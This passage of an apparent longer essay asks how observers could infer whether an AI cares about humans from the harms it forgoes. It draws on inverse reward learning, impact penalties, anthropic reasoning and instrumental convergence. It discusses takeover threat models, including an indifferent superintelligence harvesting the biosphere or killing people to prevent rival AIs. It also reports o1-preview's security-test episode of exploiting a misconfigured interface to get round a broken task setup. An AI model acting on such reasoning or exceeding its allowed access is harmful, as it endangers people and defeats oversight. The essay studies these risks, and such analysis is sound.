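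*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives another example, in which people can reach a goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, they must have kept off it on purpose, and a robot can infer that it should keep off too.

### Summing over possible pasts

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, which applies inverse planning to a single moment. They describe the room by a few features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to find the weights, written θ. For any given θ, a version of the softmax rule gives the probability of every path Alice might have taken. The probability of the room's present state, s₀, is then:

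p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(path | θ) over every path that ends in s₀

The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and improves it step by step, looking for the θ that makes the present state most probable. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains one such step. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. Every path traced backwards from the present room contains an unbroken vase, because the vase is unbroken now. But if the simulation starts where those paths began and runs forwards under the guess, Alice breaks the vase. The algorithm reduces the mismatch by lowering the reward for a broken vase, and stops when the backward and forward paths agree.

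A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can be learned from an intact vase. Alice can reach her door in 4 steps by walking through the vase or in 6 by going round it. Each step lowers her reward by 1, and β is 2. She goes round the vase only 1.8 per cent of the time if she doesn't care about it, but almost always if she cares a great deal. The intact vase is therefore about 56 times as probable if she cares a great deal, the same likelihood ratio as for the AI that chose the careful method in the earlier worked example.

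Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left out something Alice wanted. They compared it with a robot that followed only the instructions and with two robots that were also penalized for causing change. One was penalized for any difference from the scene it found. The other was penalized for any loss of future options, a measure called relative reachability.

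| Situation | Instructions alone | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks underfoot | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, full instructions | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
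| Train needs batteries, instructions mention only the door | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot penalized for any difference broke the toy train immediately, because a moving train kept changing the scene. In the battery worlds, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice starts with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, so the robot put the last battery in it, even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Both penalties counted using up a battery as damage.

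The algorithm also made mistakes. It inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to get rid of batteries would have left behind nearly the same state as wanting a running train. In the vase room, it gave carpets a small positive weight only because the usual route to her door crossed one. An observer who sees what an AI has used up or walked across could similarly confuse its means with its ends.

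### The vase nobody would have passed

In the last row of the table, the vase is on the robot's path but nowhere near the shortest path from Alice's starting point to her door. The algorithm gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she treasured it, so the room contains no information about how much she valued it.

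The calculation above gives the same result if the vase is moved to the 6-step route. An Alice who doesn't care about the vase now leaves it intact 98.2 per cent of the time, and an Alice who does care almost always leaves it intact, so the likelihood ratio is 1.02.

Shah and colleagues found that the robot did avoid the far-away vase when it did not know where Alice had started. If she might have started at the purple door, her shortest path would have gone through the vase, so its survival counts as evidence that she cared. In the invented example, if her starting point is equally likely to have put the vase on the short route or the long one, the likelihood ratio rises to 2. This uncertainty helps a robot that is trying to be careful, but it can mislead someone judging Alice. If she actually started far from the vase, the robot counts its survival as evidence of care even though she never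 had to choose whether to avoid it.

If an AI builds on an empty site and the nearest town is 500 kilometres from any site it considered, the town's survival is not evidence about the AI's objective. Most things that any agent leaves unharmed are like this. Sparing people is evidence of concern only if the AI had an easier option that would have harmed them. An observer who doesn't know which options were easy will tend to see concern where the AI simply had no reason to harm anyone.

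The longer Alice has been in the room, the more an unbroken vase suggests that she cares about it. If she has taken only one or two actions, almost any goal fits them. In the experiments, when the robot overestimated how long she had been there, it still tended to learn correctly what to avoid, but it became worse at learning what to do. If it thought she had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she didn't want apples much. A town that has stood beside an AI's building programme for ten years is likewise better evidence that the AI cares about it than a town that has stood for a week, provided that the AI has had new reasons to want the land. If the AI decided once to spare the town and never reconsidered, the ten years add little.

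### Applying the method to an AI

Shah and colleagues developed their method so that machines could infer human preferences. Some of its assumptions are much harder to satisfy when people use it to infer a machine's preferences.

Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its world works, including where Alice can walk and what breaks a vase. They call this assumption unrealistic but necessary, since without it the robot can hardly tell whether people had anything to do with the state of the room. Lindner and colleagues similarly note that the robot must distinguish what the user could not control from what she deliberately arranged. Humans looking at a very capable AI may not know what it could control. The town's survival is no evidence about the AI's objective if the AI had no way to take the town, but it is better evidence than anyone realises if the AI had an easy way that no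 human has thought of.

The method also attributes the state of the world to one agent. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain one another. Unlike a vase, a town's residents can protect themselves, with laws, locks and soldiers, so their town may be standing because of their efforts rather than the AI's.

A lack of evidence that an AI cares about people does not show that it is indifferent to them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so the researchers' algorithm for inferring preferences would not detect this preference. Similarly, an AI may value people it has never had occasion to protect. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. From the mess alone, it would be hard to infer how clean he would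 like the room to be.

Jeon and colleagues model many kinds of evidence about preferences as a person's choice from a set of options, with the softmax rule giving the probability of each choice. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the act is informative because the person could have let the robot carry on. They treat the state of the world as a choice too, from the set of all states the person could have brought about. They warn that relying on such a set can be risky, because nobody observes it directly and the robot may get it wrong. Premise 2 is a claim about what this set contains. To defend it for a real AI, an observer would have to list the methods the AI had considered and what each would have required, and most of that list would be guesswork.

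Later work has made the method practical in larger worlds. Summing over every possible past is feasible only in tiny grids, so Lindner and colleagues trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state. Their algorithm learned to make a simulated cheetah balance on its front leg from a single state of another cheetah balancing that way. It had more trouble learning to jump. The researchers suspect that a single mid-air state reveals less because it doesn't determine what the rest of the jump looked like, whereas the balancing cheetah's low joint speeds show that it isn't in the middle of a flip.

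The more elaborate method did not always help. When given one state for the running task, it scored 4,591 on average, compared with 6,466 for a simple rule that rewarded the cheetah for resembling the observed state and 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward. But the simple rule failed completely at balancing. More recently, *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) has gone back to using people's past behaviour as evidence. Its system infers a preference from what a user has done, states it in words, such as "wash fruit before eating", and plans accordingly.

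### Restraint without concern for people

Even if premise 2 holds and the AI turned down a cheaper method that would have destroyed the town, it may have no concern for the residents. A penalty on change could also have led it to build elsewhere. Researchers have worked out several such impact penalties in detail.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one called attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. Before each action, it compares how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing:

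penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s. The agent's total reward is:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the main task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 5 if the agent does nothing, and would be worth 2 and 6 after some action. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so the agent loses 0.4λ.

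The penalty counts gains in the agent's prospects as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent that expected people to switch it off would incur no penalty for preventing them, since staying on improves its prospects on every goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this penalty and adjusts λ while the agent is running, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

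Turner and colleagues tested a case directly relevant to the restraint argument, in which a human paces between the agent and its goal and is removed from the grid if the agent touches them. An ordinary agent went straight to the goal and bumped into the human. The agent with the penalty avoided the human, although its auxiliary goals were generated at random, not designed to protect people. An observer could easily have mistaken this detour for concern for the human. Across the experiments, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

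Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed the penalty that Shah and colleagues used for comparison. The reachability of a state x is 1 if the agent is already there and falls towards 0 as x takes longer to reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

penalty = (1 / number of states) × Σₓ max(reach of x from the baseline − reach of x from the present, 0)

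The baseline is the state the world would have been in without the agent's action. The basic penalty is an average that gives every state the same weight, so a future in which a resident is alive counts no more than one in which a particular crate is in the middle of the floor. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could later supply weights for the states they value.

The reasoning behind a third penalty is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore give the agent a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks:

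bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Suppose an agent receives a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task consists of reaching one particular state, and all are equally likely. The bonus is larger the sooner the agent could complete these tasks from its current state, and it also scales with the importance of future tasks. The agent receives the full bonus when the current task ends and a small constant fraction of it before then. This bonus gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because future tasks might involve the food. A revised bonus counts a future task only as far as the agent could also have completed it after doing nothing. In worlds without chance events, the revised bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

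### Telling an impact penalty from concern

An observer can tell the two explanations apart by looking at how the AI treats something that is as irreplaceable as the town but matters to no human. Suppose the cheaper site contains a sealed cave full of crystals that nobody knows about or would miss. An AI with an impact penalty has a reason to spare the cave, while an AI that spared the town out of concern for its residents does not.

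This numerical example of the test uses the costs and β from the earlier worked example. Destroying either the town or the cave counts as 10 units of impact, but only destroying the town lowers human welfare, also by 10. One AI has ρ = 0.3 and no impact penalty, while another has ρ = 0 and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of impact.

| | Chance of sparing the town | Chance of sparing the cave |
|---|---|---|
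| AI with concern for humans | 88% | 1.8% |
| AI with an impact penalty | 88% | 88% |

An observer cannot tell the two AIs apart by what they do to the town, however often the experiment is repeated. Sparing the cave is about 49 times more probable under the impact penalty than under concern, while destroying it is about 8 times more probable under concern.

It may be hard to find a lifeless object as irreplaceable as the town. Killing 2,000 people closes off everything they might have done, and few objects offer as many possibilities. An AI that spares the town and destroys the cave may have a penalty that the cave was too small to trigger, so the comparison should use the largest and most intricate object available. Sparing the cave could also mislead, because an AI that cares about humans might spare it in case somebody finds it one day and likes it.

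Designers could also choose auxiliary goals that reflect human interests. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that first learns to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and is later given a penalty based on those goals. It would avoid disturbing vases, making messes and interfering with the widget-making equipment, but would do little to protect unknown caves. An observer using the cave test would then infer concern for humans, although none of the agent's goals depends on humans.

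It therefore helps to look at harms that an impact penalty does little to prevent. One is suffering with no lasting effects, such as an hour of pain that people recover from completely and that changes nothing they do later. An AI concerned with human welfare would put effort into preventing this pain, but the pain might barely increase an impact penalty. Another is harm that the AI did not cause. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explain that bad outcomes of the default course of action do not count as side effects, so their penalty gives an agent no reason to rescue people from a flood.

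Some early versions of these penalties also produced behaviour that concern would not explain. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The penalty compared the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so keeping it intact counted as a continuing deviation. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. In another experiment, an agent whose baseline was the starting state took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry human could eat it. Better baselines removed both faults, but if an AI rescued people and then returned them to danger, this kind of penalty would be a likely explanation.

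### The survivors' problem

People who judge an AI by what it has left unharmed may be among the things it could have destroyed. If it had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice. Some philosophers would argue that survivors therefore cannot treat their own survival as evidence.

Philosophers have debated what a survivor can infer from being left unharmed, using a case by John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad, all the marksmen fire, and all of them miss. He concludes that they meant to miss. Leslie was defending an argument about the physical constants of the universe. These appear to lie in the narrow range that permits life, and some people therefore attribute them to a designer. *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument* (Schnall, 2009) discusses the objection that this argument ignores an observation selection effect, namely that living beings could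 not have observed constants that rule out life.

Elliott Sober raised that objection and applied it to the prisoner as well. An example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington illustrates it. If a fishing net lets through every fish shorter than ten inches, a catch of long fish doesn't show that the lake has no short ones, because the net could not have caught them. Likewise, the prisoner could not have observed that he was dead.

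Suppose twelve marksmen each fire once at a prisoner, and each would miss one shot in ten when trying to hit. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twelve miss by accident is one in a trillion. If they meant to miss, the prisoner's survival is almost certain, so the likelihood ratio in favour of deliberate missing is about a trillion. But if the prisoner calculates the ratio given that he is alive to observe the result, his survival has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing about whether they meant to miss.

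Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, objects that Sober's view would rule out plainly correct inferences in everyday cases, and attributes the error to a confusion about background information. The selection effect is the conditional statement that if the prisoner observes anything, he is alive. This is true whatever the marksmen intended, so adding it to the background information leaves both likelihoods unchanged. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 only if the background also includes the fact that he is alive, which is the evidence he was trying to assess. Weisberg concludes that a selection effect doesn't make the observation of life-permitting constants uninformative either.

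The earlier example of 1,000 AIs supports Weisberg. If each AI is in a separate world and kills everyone there unless it chooses the harmless method, people survive in 170 worlds. In 80 of these, or 47 per cent, the AI gives humans weight. If all the survivors followed Sober and kept their original estimate of 10 per cent, they would expect only 17 such worlds among the 170, which is far too pessimistic.

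This calculation works only if the 10 per cent is an estimate for all 1,000 worlds. If the survivors got the figure by studying AIs in worlds where people were still alive, it already reflects survival, and adjusting it for survival would count the same evidence twice.

The disagreement continues. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasons from a first-person perspective to reject the fine-tuning argument, without using the notion of an observation selection effect. The discussion there also raises the possibility that the marksmen missed because they were poor shots. Similarly, an AI might leave humans unharmed because it is incompetent. Even if the marksmen missed on purpose, they may have wanted only to frighten the prisoner, so he can't infer that they cared about him.

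Like the prisoner, people who live through the arrival of a powerful AI exist beforehand, and they can write down how likely they are to survive if the AI is indifferent and if it is not. Nobody could make such estimates before the universe's physical constants were fixed. Even someone who accepts Sober's objection to the design argument could therefore accept that these people can learn from their survival. Children born afterwards could not have made the estimates in advance, but they could read the ones their parents wrote down.

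Even if Sober is right about the survivors too, his objection covers only what an observer was bound to observe. A woman who sees that the next town is still standing might have seen it in ruins, so its survival is evidence for her even under his rule. But if the AI would kill either everyone or no one, her being alive already means that everyone else is alive, and seeing the town gives her no further evidence.

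How the AI treats the survivors also escapes the objection, because people can survive in many conditions. They may be hungry, confined to a small reserve or short of clean water, or the AI may have gone to some trouble to leave their farms and rivers alone. Suppose 90 per cent of the AIs that spare people and give them weight also leave their farms and rivers alone, while only 10 per cent of the indifferent AIs that spare people do. Good treatment then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Someone who follows Sober starts with a 10 per cent probability that the AI gives people weight, ignores survival and ends at 50 per cent. Someone who follows Weisberg starts from the 47 per cent that survival already justified and ends at 89 per cent.

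Good treatment of humans, like their survival, can be explained without assuming that the AI's objective concerns them. An AI penalised for its impact on the world would leave people alone, but it would leave rivers alone too. An AI that needed healthy workers would feed them. There is also a selection effect, because people can judge only from what they are able to find out. If an AI controlled the news and all travel, survivors would see only well-treated people, whether or not others were suffering.

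## What an AI indifferent to humans would do

In the worked example, an indifferent AI chose the careful method only 1.8 per cent of the time. This figure depends on premise 1, that such an AI uses the cheapest effective method regardless of how that method affects people. The premise is easy to accept for a paperclip maximiser, which can spend every dollar it saves on wire. But an AI might have a goal that an extra 40 million dollars would do little to advance, or it might not try very hard to save money.

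### Why indifference could be destructive

Resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking AI systems would have drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Premise 1 relies mainly on the drive towards efficiency. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a version of his lecture, explains that efficiency improvements are so valuable for such a system because a better algorithm improves its performance for the rest of its existence.

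Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that things such as survival, technology and resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to file them. Similarly, an AI could level a town for the sake of 40 million dollars without having any urge to destroy it.

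Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computing hardware would always be useful to it, and humans are made of usable matter and might interfere with its work. The AI might cooperate with humans for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. Bostrom warns that "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

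Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us* applies this reasoning to a superintelligent AI that is indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. He first argues that the AI could burn living things for energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day's sunlight. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

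Soares argues that an AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere for energy even though the rest of the solar system holds far more, because it could harvest both. The biosphere is worth harvesting as long as it yields more energy than the harvest uses. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, taking the Sun's energy would be fatal to humans. If the AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, the Earth would freeze.

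In his last step, Soares argues that humans would be a danger to the AI, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously rival it. He expects that killing everyone would be easier for the AI than watching everyone or securing all its infrastructure against whatever humans built next.

Under the earlier distinctions, people who froze in the dark would die as a side effect, while people killed to prevent a rival AI would die as a means. Burning people for fuel is hard to classify, like the earlier case of using their atoms. None of this requires hostility, since the lethal course also takes fewer resources at each step. If Soares is right, an indifferent AI that followed premise 1 would therefore take several steps that were each enough to kill everyone.

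### How much the AI would save

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the post should have used numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by "something like 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion". He thought the more plausible danger was that an AI developing at full speed would ruin the climate. He roughly estimated that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year", losing it a tiny share of the resources it could eventually reach. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible even compared with that loss.

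Christiano also gave little weight to the danger from a rival AI, at least once the first AI was very powerful. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion by devoting less than a trillionth of its resources to security. Another commenter added that running several superintelligent guards for every living person would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use.

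Eliezer Yudkowsky later worked out the price of sunlight, in a post republished by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. The Earth has a radius R of 6.4 million metres and is at a distance d of 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of the Sun's light that falls on it is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius d:

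πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere large enough to light the Earth would therefore reduce the AI's energy supply by about one part in 2.2 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he doesn't give that sum to everyone who asks, and his wealth is no reason to expect him to.

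So the two sides roughly agree about the size of the saving, and they largely agree about premise 1. Soares told Christiano that the post was meant to explain only why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and Christiano accepted that such an AI might do so. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of Yudkowsky's post on LessWrong, also began by agreeing with the claim about superintelligences that don't care about people. But Christiano doubts that a real AI would be completely indifferent. He argued that when the saving is so small, even a tiny preference for or against humans would matter more than the resources.

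What an AI gains by not sparing humans is not always small, however. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies out after an AI takeover, the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AIs. A head start of a few days adds almost nothing to the resources the AIs will ever have in total, but it could win one of them a much larger share. He also thinks a weak AI might find it hard to be safe from humans without killing them. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that fights over resources would be short.

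How much an AI gives up by showing restraint depends on when it does so. If a rival is catching up, an AI that accepts a month's delay to keep the Earth habitable gives up far more than one that accepts the same delay after it has won. Its restraint is therefore better evidence of concern for humans.

### What a small saving does to the evidence

In the worked example, the careful method cost 2 units more than the destructive one. The next table shows how the evidence changes as that gap shrinks, with β still at 2 and the observer still starting from a 1 per cent probability that the AI has ρ = 1. The last column gives the gap in dollars for each of the town's 2,000 residents.

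| Extra cost of the careful method | Chance that an indifferent AI chooses it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ρ = 1 after a careful choice | Extra cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 56 | 36% | $20,000 |
| 1 | 12% | 8.4 | 7.8% | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 2.2 | 2.2% | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 2.0 | 2.0% | $100 |

When the gap is only 0.01, the indifferent AI is almost equally likely to choose either method, so sparing the town only about doubles the odds that ρ = 1. This raises an observer's probability from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, and the 67 per cent is mostly due to the high starting point.

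The ratio stays near 2 because there are two methods and one of them is harmless. An indifferent AI picks at random when both methods take the same resources, so it spares the town half the time, while an AI with ρ = 1 always spares it. With more methods, all taking the same resources, the ratio would be 1 divided by the share of methods that are harmless. It would be 10 if only one method in ten spared the town, and 1.1 if nine in ten did. When avoiding harm takes almost no extra resources, an observer therefore learns more from the share of methods that are harmful than from the amount of extra resources needed.

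Slight concern is even harder to detect. Suppose the gap is 0.01 and the AI has ρ = 0.01, so that it values sparing a resident at 1,000 dollars, ten times what this costs. At β = 2 it still chooses the careful method only 54.5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio between this AI and an indifferent one is 1.1. The tiny preferences Christiano has in mind would be almost impossible to detect from the choices of an AI that makes this many errors.

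The fewer errors an AI makes (the higher its β), the smaller the cost gap needed to test whether it is indifferent. The probability that an indifferent AI picks the cheaper method depends only on β times the cost gap, so a gap of 0.01 at β = 400 is as informative as a gap of 2 at β = 2. A perfect optimiser takes every saving, however small, so if it spares the town when the careful method costs even one dollar more and nothing else is at stake, it cannot be indifferent.

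Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to come close to this ideal. His example is Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. Programmers could make a version that gives away an occasional pawn when it is sure to win, but that version would be no simpler to build, because Stockfish defends its pawns as a result of the same search for winning positions that makes it strong.

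Even a perfect optimiser needs accurate information to choose the cheaper method reliably. Suppose a careful method and a destructive one each cost about 100 million dollars, the destructive one is 1,000 dollars cheaper, and the AI's estimate of each cost is typically wrong by 1 million dollars. If the errors are independent, an AI that always picks the method with the lower estimate will pick the careful one 49.97 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as if it chose at random.

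The Dyson sphere avoids this difficulty. The AI only has to check whether the panel that would shade the Earth collects more energy than it takes to build, just as Soares's AI only has to check whether the biosphere yields more than the harvest uses. A saving of one part in two billion can be easy to see when the AI is considering one more piece of a plan rather than comparing the totals for two enormous projects.

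A perfect optimiser's restraint also proves fairly little. If the empty site cost only 100 dollars more per resident, the AI values a resident's survival at 100 dollars at least, and possibly no more. It could level the town the following year to save 300,000 dollars. Its concern is real, but nobody should rely on it when sparing people becomes expensive.

Destruction is most informative when restraint would have been cheap. In the earlier example, sparing the town cost 20,000 dollars per resident, so an AI that destroyed it could have been either indifferent or slightly concerned about the residents. If a very precise AI destroys a town to save only 100 dollars per resident, an observer can rule out even slight concern. Sparing a town, on the other hand, is more informative the more it costs the AI.

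### Goals with limits

The paperclip maximiser always has a use for more resources, but an AI with a different goal might not. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This AI has no reason to hoard resources or to take people apart for their atoms, since either would delay the delivery.

Bostrom had already considered limited goals and thought that many would still call for unlimited resources. An AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use the rest of the universe to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Once the AI can make probes that copy themselves, further expansion takes so few resources that even a very small benefit would justify it.

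A limit on quantity may not help either. An AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be certain that it has made them correctly. It could use more resources to keep checking, and Bostrom argues that it would do so as long as it had nothing better to do. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of his later book, classes the same problem as "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

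This argument assumes, as Bostrom states, that the AI loses nothing it cares about by making extra checks. Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that it has met its paperclip goal, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.09 percentage points of certainty, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If the AI treats the resources used in each check as a loss of 0.01 points, it makes one check and stops. Even a slight aversion to waste would end the checking, but the designers would have to remember to include it.

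Limited goals create a different problem for the restraint argument, because an AI with such a goal can spend a lot of money while giving up very little reward. The 32-paperclip AI values 40 million dollars only for what the money adds to its chance of having 32 paperclips. If the money adds one in a million to that chance, the AI gives up almost nothing by building on the empty site. An observer who sees it spend the 40 million will think it has made a large sacrifice. The likelihood ratio of 56 assumed that each unit of money was worth one unit of reward to the AI, which is far from true here.

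Premise 1 remains true of this AI if it is a perfect optimiser, since it would level the town for one chance in a million. An AI with ordinary errors is almost as likely to spare the town as to level it. An observer therefore needs some reason to think that the AI had other uses for the money before treating an expensive act of restraint as strong evidence.

*Superintelligence 12* lists other goals that make large investments less attractive, including goals with a short time horizon and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Bostrom grants that an AI that heavily discounts the future may not bother to develop new technology. But a short horizon does not always protect people, because, as Christiano points out, such an AI may refuse to delay its expansion for their sake. If connecting the empty site to power and water takes an extra month, an AI that needs its facilities soon has a stronger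 reason to level the town than a patient one.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed giving an AI the goal of making ten paperclips and then stopping, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI that can understand the part about paperclips should be able to understand the rest. Whether or not the proposal would work, it isn't a counterexample to premise 1. If the AI's terminal goals include not killing people, it isn't indifferent to them. If they only forbid disturbing the world, its restraint comes from an impact penalty.

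### AIs that settle for good enough

Some agents, called satisficers (a term associated with the economist Herbert Simon), accept any option that meets a certain standard instead of looking for the best one. Suppose the AI has a budget of 110 million dollars and accepts any site within it. The town site and the empty site both qualify, and the AI may take whichever it looked at first. Premise 1 is false of such an AI. If it is equally likely to look at either site first, sparing the town has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

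Yudkowsky doubts that the most capable AIs will be like this. He argues that if an AI from OpenAI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Training AIs on harder and harder problems also tends to make them persistent. He cites a security exercise in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into a computer system to retrieve some text. The system had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the system and ordered it to print the text.

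That episode is good evidence that the model persisted when its task seemed impossible. It is weaker evidence about premise 1, because nobody stood to be hurt and the model was looking for any way to succeed, not the easiest one. The commercial argument is also about which AIs companies will tend to build. An observer can infer from it that most powerful AIs will probably be persistent, but not whether the AI they are observing is an exception.

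Yudkowsky's more technical argument is that satisficing may not last. A satisficer wants its work done adequately, and building a maximiser to do it is an adequate plan, just as a very lazy person might be glad to have servants who were not lazy. But a satisficer has no more reason to choose this plan than any other that meets its standard. The argument shows that a satisficer could produce a maximiser, but this would be likely only under some further condition, such as the AI coming across a ready-made maximiser before any other option.

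An observer can at least look for satisficing in decisions that affect nobody. If the AI regularly pays 100 million dollars for something it could have had for 60 million, concern for humans isn't needed to explain why it didn't save 40 million by harming the town.

### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Some philosophers question whether the convergence thesis supports such confident predictions. Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources, technology and the like would be valuable for an AI to have, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

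This is a serious objection to the prediction that an AI will set out to gather resources, but it has less force against premise 1. The AI in the example has to build somewhere, and choosing the cheaper site takes no extra effort, so it can save money without setting out to acquire it. Gallow would still insist that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and that an observer who knows nothing about an AI's desires can't be sure what counts as a cost to it. Land, machines, labour and time are costs to most human builders, but an AI might not mind using up some of them.

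Gallow also tests the convergence thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies her. These numbers are independent of one another, have the same average and are spread symmetrically around it. Gallow proves that for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, so if she had only two sites to choose from, she would spare the town half the time.

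That would reduce the likelihood ratio for restraint to 2 at most, whatever the difference in cost. But Sia isn't indifferent to humans in the sense premise 1 requires. A world with the town and an otherwise identical world without it receive separate random numbers, so she will almost certainly prefer one of them. Gallow's result is more relevant to the prior, that is, how often an AI with unplanned desires would happen to want the town to survive.

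Commenters on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of Gallow's paper, objected that a real agent's desires would not be independent in this way, because an agent that likes one world will probably like a very similar one. If Sia values two worlds that differ only in the town nearly equally, she barely cares about the town, and the 40 million dollars may determine her choice after all.

Gallow finds that even with random desires, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires and to make choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to gather resources or to stay alive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same decision again. Her tendency to keep choices open makes her more likely to play. Gallow concludes that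 the convergence thesis is "mostly false".

One commenter on the draft thought Gallow had left out the point of convergence, which is to get into a better position for later. The commenter expected most random desires to favour gaining technology and resources in a long-running world where an agent could get them early and use them afterwards. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about that case. More plans begin with gaining technology and resources, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be larger.

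The commenter answered that Gallow's result about pairs of plans doesn't settle the question, because two plans can be equally likely to be the better one even though nearly all of the best plans begin in the same way. Suppose an AI could bring about 1,000 outcomes, 100 of them directly and the other 900 only if it first builds a certain machine. If its desires are random, there is a 50% chance that it prefers a given direct outcome to a given outcome that requires the machine. But there is a 90% chance that the outcome it wants most requires the machine, so it will probably start by building it.

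The commenter also suggested a case designed to remove both effects Gallow had mentioned. In a fully predictable world with the same number of actions available at every step, an AI could either make small changes throughout or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. The commenter expected improving the technology first to be the better choice under most random desires, but did not prove it.

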